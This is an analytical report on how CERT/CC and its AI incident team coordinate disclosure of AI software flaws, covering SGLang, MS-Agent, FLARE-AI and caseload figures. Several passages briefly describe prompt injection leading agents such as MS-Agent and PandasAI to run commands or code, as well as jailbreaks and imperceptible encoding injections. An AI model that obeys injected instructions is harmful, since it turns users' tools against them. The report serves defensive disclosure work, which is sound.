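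Prompt injection is more distinctive of AI systems because a language model takes in both commands and data as text, while a conventional program can keep them separate. Even if ModelScope repaired its command filter, its agent could still follow instructions in a malicious document in some way the filter allows. Much of CERT/CC's advice on MS-Agent is therefore about limiting what a misled agent can do. McIlvenny would presumably class such cases as combined attacks.

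AI servers also hold unusual things to steal. One of the July flaws in SGLang could let an attacker copy a model's weights, which may have been expensive to produce. A server also has to process users' requests in readable form, even if the operator has promised to keep them confidential. In November 2026, an attacker gained this kind of access at NEAR AI, a company that runs models for customers in protected hardware environments. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker used an SGLang flaw to run code inside one such environment and could have read requests there, including confidential ones. The attacker also took the account details of about 100 users and data from 18 agents, including chat histories.

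### Should CERT/CC publish without a patch?

The case for publishing is strongest for SGLang. Its users can block outside access to the server and turn off features they do not need without the maintainers' help, but they would have had little reason to if CERT/CC had not published. Publication also seems to have led to fixes. Five weeks of private messages before the March note produced nothing, but a week after the note appeared, a contributor cited it in proposing a fix. The fix for the April flaw came nine days after publication.

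Keeping a flaw secret also protects users less if other people can find it. Orca and Antiproof found the same SGLang flaw within about five weeks of each other. AI probably makes such overlap more common. Antiproof's *Find zero-days* describes an AI system that looks for vulnerabilities on its own, and attackers can use similar tools. In November, attackers' AI agents exploited a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images, before the flaw was public, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

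However, attackers can learn from a note where to look. CERT/CC leaves out working attacks but often names the vulnerable function and sometimes links to the source file. Those who report a flaw may publish more detail. Orca published attack code with its article while SGLang had no official patch, and wrote that turning such a flaw into a usable attack takes minimal effort. Many people who run SGLang will never see the note, and they are worse off if an attacker reads it.

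There is little evidence of how often attackers exploit such flaws. Orca knew of no attacks using the March flaws when it published. Wiz mentions reports that the April flaw was exploited but identifies no confirmed attacker, and the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. The catalogue does include flaws in other AI software. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that CISA had added one in LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models.

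The NEAR AI break-in does not settle the question either. The company did not give a CVE ID for the flaw, but it said it had reported the flaw to SGLang, which suggests it thought the maintainers did not know about it. If they did not, the attacker did not learn of it from CERT/CC. If the flaw was one of the 14, NEAR AI had more than three months to act on the notes before the break-in.

Users of MS-Agent benefit less from publication of the flaw. CERT/CC advised them to let the agent read only content that they trust or have checked, which rules out many of the jobs people want an agent for. A sandbox is more practical, but someone has to set it up. Even so, a user who knows about the flaw can decide not to give the agent a shell.

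CERT/CC could publish the precautions first and withhold the technical details for a few more weeks. This would help little with SGLang, because anyone can search its public code for uses of pickle. It might be worth trying for a subtler flaw like Ollama's, where the advice to restrict model uploads makes sense without explaining how the memory leak works.

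## What is known about the caseload and its effect

Neither AISIRT nor CERT/CC appears to have published the total number of AI reports it receives. The best public substitute is the number of vulnerability notes about AI, which must be lower because CERT/CC does not write a note for every report. The notes also leave out most of AISIRT's incident response and the research that Carnegie Mellon University said the team would lead.

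### Notes about AI since 2023

CERT/CC published at least 24 notes about AI between February 2023 and 26 October 2026, all of them after the start of 2024. The count covers notes whose titles name an AI model or a product made mainly for building, running or using AI. It omits October to December 2024 and a few shorter periods, so the real total may be slightly higher.

| Type | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Subjects |
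|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0 | 2 | 0 | ChatGPT-4o; eight chatbot services |
| Software that runs models | 0 | 0 | 7 | SGLang (five notes), Ollama, ExLlamaV3 |
| Tools for building agents and AI applications | 0 | 1 | 4 | Langchaingo, MS-Agent, CrewAI, Terrarium, Bisheng |
| Machine-learning libraries | 1 | 1 | 1 | Keras, PyTorch Lightning, MLflow |
| AI applications | 0 | 2 | 4 | PandasAI, voice agents, The Librarian, LibreChat, Sentry Seer, Kotaemon |
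| Hardware | 1 | 0 | 0 | Graphics processors |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 16 | |

A few of these choices are debatable. The table includes Terrarium, a sandbox for running code, because people mainly use it to run code that language models write. It leaves out CERT/CC's 2024 note on the R programming language because statisticians use R for much besides AI.

The first of the 24 notes, from 16 January 2024, concerned graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation for language models. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found that one program running on a GPU could read another program's values from the chip's local memory, a small, fast working area. According to CERT/CC, this could happen even between programs or users that the system was supposed to keep apart. If the other program was a language model, the values might include parts of its calculations for someone's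 private conversation.

The Keras note followed in April. Keras is a library for building neural networks, and its Lambda layers let developers put their own Python code inside a model, so someone who loads a stranger's model may also run the stranger's code. Developers are still making the mistake of loading untrusted data unsafely. CERT/CC publicized it again in 2025, in a note on PyTorch Lightning, and for a third consecutive year in 2026, when it wrote about SGLang and MLflow. Most of SGLang's flaws involved a data format called pickle. MLflow already had a control on pickle, but CERT/CC reported that two MLflow components bypassed it.

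AI notes rose from six in 2025 to 16 in 2026, but CERT/CC also published far more notes on other subjects. For the periods counted, AI's share of all notes rose from 13% (6 of 46) to 16% (16 of 101). Two more AI notes in 2025 would have erased that difference. Five of the 16 notes in 2026 concern SGLang, so that year's count also reflects problems in one project.

### How the notes compare with all known AI flaws

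CERT/CC's notes cover a small fraction of disclosed AI flaws. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted 2,130 AI-related CVE entries in 2025 alone, compared with CERT/CC's six notes. One note can cover several flaws, but even three or four per note would be only about 1% of Trend Micro's total.

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* gives a much lower count. It used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025, and judged about 1.57% of them relevant to AI. That is roughly 2,000 in five years, fewer than Trend Micro found in one. The two probably used different definitions of "AI-related". Trend Micro also sells security products, so it has some reason to prefer a broad definition.

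Both put AI's share of all CVE entries well below its share of CERT/CC's notes. Trend Micro put it at 4.42% for 2025, about a third of the 13% among the notes. CERT/CC's priorities may explain much of the gap. It favours flaws that affect several vendors, flaws that threaten safety, critical infrastructure or national security, and reports from sectors that are new to vulnerability disclosure. It may also step in when a finder and a vendor can no longer work together. AI companies are mostly new to disclosure, and finders like Kuszmar came to CERT/CC after the vendor had not helped.

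This makes the notes a poor guide to how often AI vendors ignore reports. A finder has little reason to involve CERT/CC if the vendor answers promptly and fixes the flaw, so silence from vendors is probably far more common in the notes than in reports overall. The notes may also make CERT/CC look less effective than it is, because in many of its cases contacting the vendor directly has already failed.

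### The team's own lessons

AISIRT's leaders presented their early lessons at the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting, in May 2024. The Software Engineering Institute followed with a paper, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, in August and a podcast in September.

Their main lesson at the conference was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, which belong in the procedures that security teams already have. Most of the later notes fit that lesson. Judging by titles and summaries, about 17 of the 24 concern ordinary flaws, such as missing access checks or unsafe loading of data. One of the plainest, in the chat application LibreChat, doesn't require an attacker to fool a language model. According to Vulners, a search service that copies CERT/CC's notes, a logged-in attacker could forge log entries by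 inserting line breaks into text that LibreChat writes to its logs.

The other seven or so depend at least partly on what a model does with its input. They include the two jailbreak notes and the notes on MS-Agent, CrewAI and PandasAI. PandasAI lets people ask questions about data in everyday language, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make it run Python code.

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* found that about 1.05% of all the entries were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, meaning the software and components used to build AI systems. About 0.52% involved attacks on the AI itself. Traditional flaws therefore made up about two thirds of the AI-related entries, close to the proportion in CERT/CC's notes.

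This evidence is partly circular, though. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability suits ordinary flaws and excludes many jailbreaks, so a study of CVE entries will find mostly ordinary AI flaws. Finders may also know where to report a software bug but not where to report a model that behaves badly. The lesson seems right about the flaws that reach a coordinator, but it is less certain for all the ways people can attack AI.

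None of the 24 titles is about poisoned training data or altered images that fool a classifier, problems that McIlvenny categorized as weaknesses in machine learning. Yet Touhill said in 2023 that CERT/CC was already receiving reports of attacks on algorithms and through the data supply chain, so the mix of published notes differs from the mix of reports he described. CERT/CC may have declined those reports, vendors may have handled them privately, or they may have turned out to be something else.

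The second lesson from the conference was that the tools for finding AI vulnerabilities were inadequate. That is now partly out of date, since AI helped find the Ollama flaw. But that flaw was in source code, which a tool can read line by line. A model that has learned something harmful from a few poisoned examples has no faulty line to find, and the notes contain no evidence that tools for detecting that problem are now adequate.

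Better tools for finding flaws in code create more work for coordinators. CERT/CC already turned away good reports for lack of staff, and its output more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. If AI keeps making flaws easier to find, there will be too few people who can check a report, reach the right maintainer and get an answer.

### FLARE-AI and the flaws nobody reports

McIlvenny thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported because the field has had no formal way to report them. In an interview with Carnegie Mellon University, she added that people who do report a flaw often "spot a problem in a particular model or system" and send it to a single vendor without checking whether other companies' products share it.

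Part of her remedy is FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting platform that she advised. A user fills in one form, which FLARE-AI turns into a standardized, machine-readable report. The user then chooses the recipients, which can include the SEI, government agencies, AI incident databases, sites that host models, and the developers. Greg Strom, an SEI software engineer, did the technical work that connects the platform to VINCE.

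CERT/CC and AISIRT jointly review reports sent to the SEI, and during the review they can look for the same flaw in other products. FLARE-AI could let someone report a flaw without knowing that CERT/CC exists, but the coordinators would still have to do the checking and persuading.

In its account, the university does not say how many people have used FLARE-AI, how many reports have reached VINCE, or whether any has led to a fix. FLARE-AI was publicized only in July 2026, and CERT/CC normally waits 45 days before publishing, so the first results are unlikely to have appeared before September. None of CERT/CC's titles since then mentions the platform, but titles would not normally include the source of a report.

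McIlvenny's claim about unreported flaws is plausible but very hard to test. She leads AISIRT and advised FLARE-AI, so she knows the subject well but also has a stake in the answer. Kuszmar's months of failed attempts to report his jailbreak support her claim, since a less persistent finder would have given up and left it unreported. A rise in reports through FLARE-AI would not be clear evidence, because AI tools are also increasing the number of flaws found. Many reports from people who had never reported a security flaw before, or about problems they had noticed long ago but not reported, would be stronger evidence.

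FLARE-AI grew out of a 2024 workshop on evaluation of AI by outsiders. McIlvenny spoke at the workshop and coauthored the resulting paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The workshop's participants called for three changes: standardized reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and better infrastructure for sharing findings. FLARE-AI supplies a standard report and some of the infrastructure. The disclosure programmes are up to the companies, and a company that treats jailbreaks as out of scope still won't act on a well-formatted report about one.

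### Is there outside evidence of an effect?

No independent evaluation of AISIRT appears to exist. The university and the team's own leaders are the source of most claims about its value.

The clearest evidence of an effect is still a handful of cases, such as the SGLang repair that followed CERT/CC's March note. Orca had published before CERT/CC, so CERT/CC can't take all the credit even for that repair. It is also easy to underestimate the effect, because users may have protected themselves after reading a note even when the maintainer never answered CERT/CC, and nobody counts those users.

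The listings do not show how many flaws have fixes. CERT/CC published its PandasAI note in February 2025 and had not revised it by late October. By May 2026 it had also not revised its September 2025 note on Langchaingo, a library for building applications on language models. An unrevised note might describe a flaw that remains open, one that the developer fixed before publication, or one that the developer fixed later without CERT/CC noticing, as happened with SGLang's April flaw.

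Research on AI disclosure suggests that the difficulties extend beyond CERT/CC's cases. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports that Boucher and colleagues told several companies that their commercial language-processing models were vulnerable to "a single imperceptible encoding injection". Such an attack changes the computer codes behind a text so that it looks the same to a person but different to the model. The companies gave little response. The paper compares this with the reception that people who find traditional vulnerabilities often get, so unresponsiveness is at least partly an older problem that AI companies share.

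It also explains why AI vulnerabilities are harder to classify, report and repair. They often exploit systems that work by probability, and they fall outside the threats that security teams traditionally plan for. CERT/CC had all of these difficulties with the 2025 jailbreaks.

*Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) goes further than AISIRT's leaders by arguing that established disclosure methods will fail for AI security. It proposes that an independent third party handle the problem. AISIRT and CERT/CC are already fairly close to this, since they are independent of the vendors, though the US government sponsors them. Their cases support the paper's argument more for chatbots than for software such as SGLang, where the eventual fixes were conventional.

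According to the same paper, legislation requires organisations to describe the harm and impact of AI incidents but not their security causes, and most voluntary reporting schemes do not focus on security either. CERT/CC's notes explain the flaw but seldom mention a victim. To learn whether coordination prevents harm, somebody would have to match incidents with the flaws behind them. This is hard, since even NEAR AI's detailed report on its own break-in did not include a CVE ID.

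US federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse as part of an effort to better coordinate how AI vulnerabilities are found, confirmed and repaired. The university says FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could be part of that effort. A clearinghouse could notice when two companies have found the same flaw, as Orca and Antiproof did with SGLang, and save them from working on it separately. It could also pay for the specialists that CERT/CC lacks.

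A clearinghouse could not make a volunteer maintainer answer email, and its collection of unrepaired flaws would be a target for intelligence services. It would also need a rule about publication. CERT/CC's deadline lets it publish when a vendor does nothing, while a new government body might come under pressure to keep a serious flaw secret for longer. If CERT/CC had to wait for the clearinghouse's permission, it could lose its main way of getting a reluctant vendor to act.

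AISIRT could make its effect easier to judge with little effort. Each year it could publish how many AI reports it received and declined, how many vendors replied, and how many flaws had a confirmed fix after six months. It could do this without naming vendors or describing unfixed flaws. Researchers could then compare the results with those for similar flaws that finders reported directly to developers, taking into account that CERT/CC tends to get harder cases.
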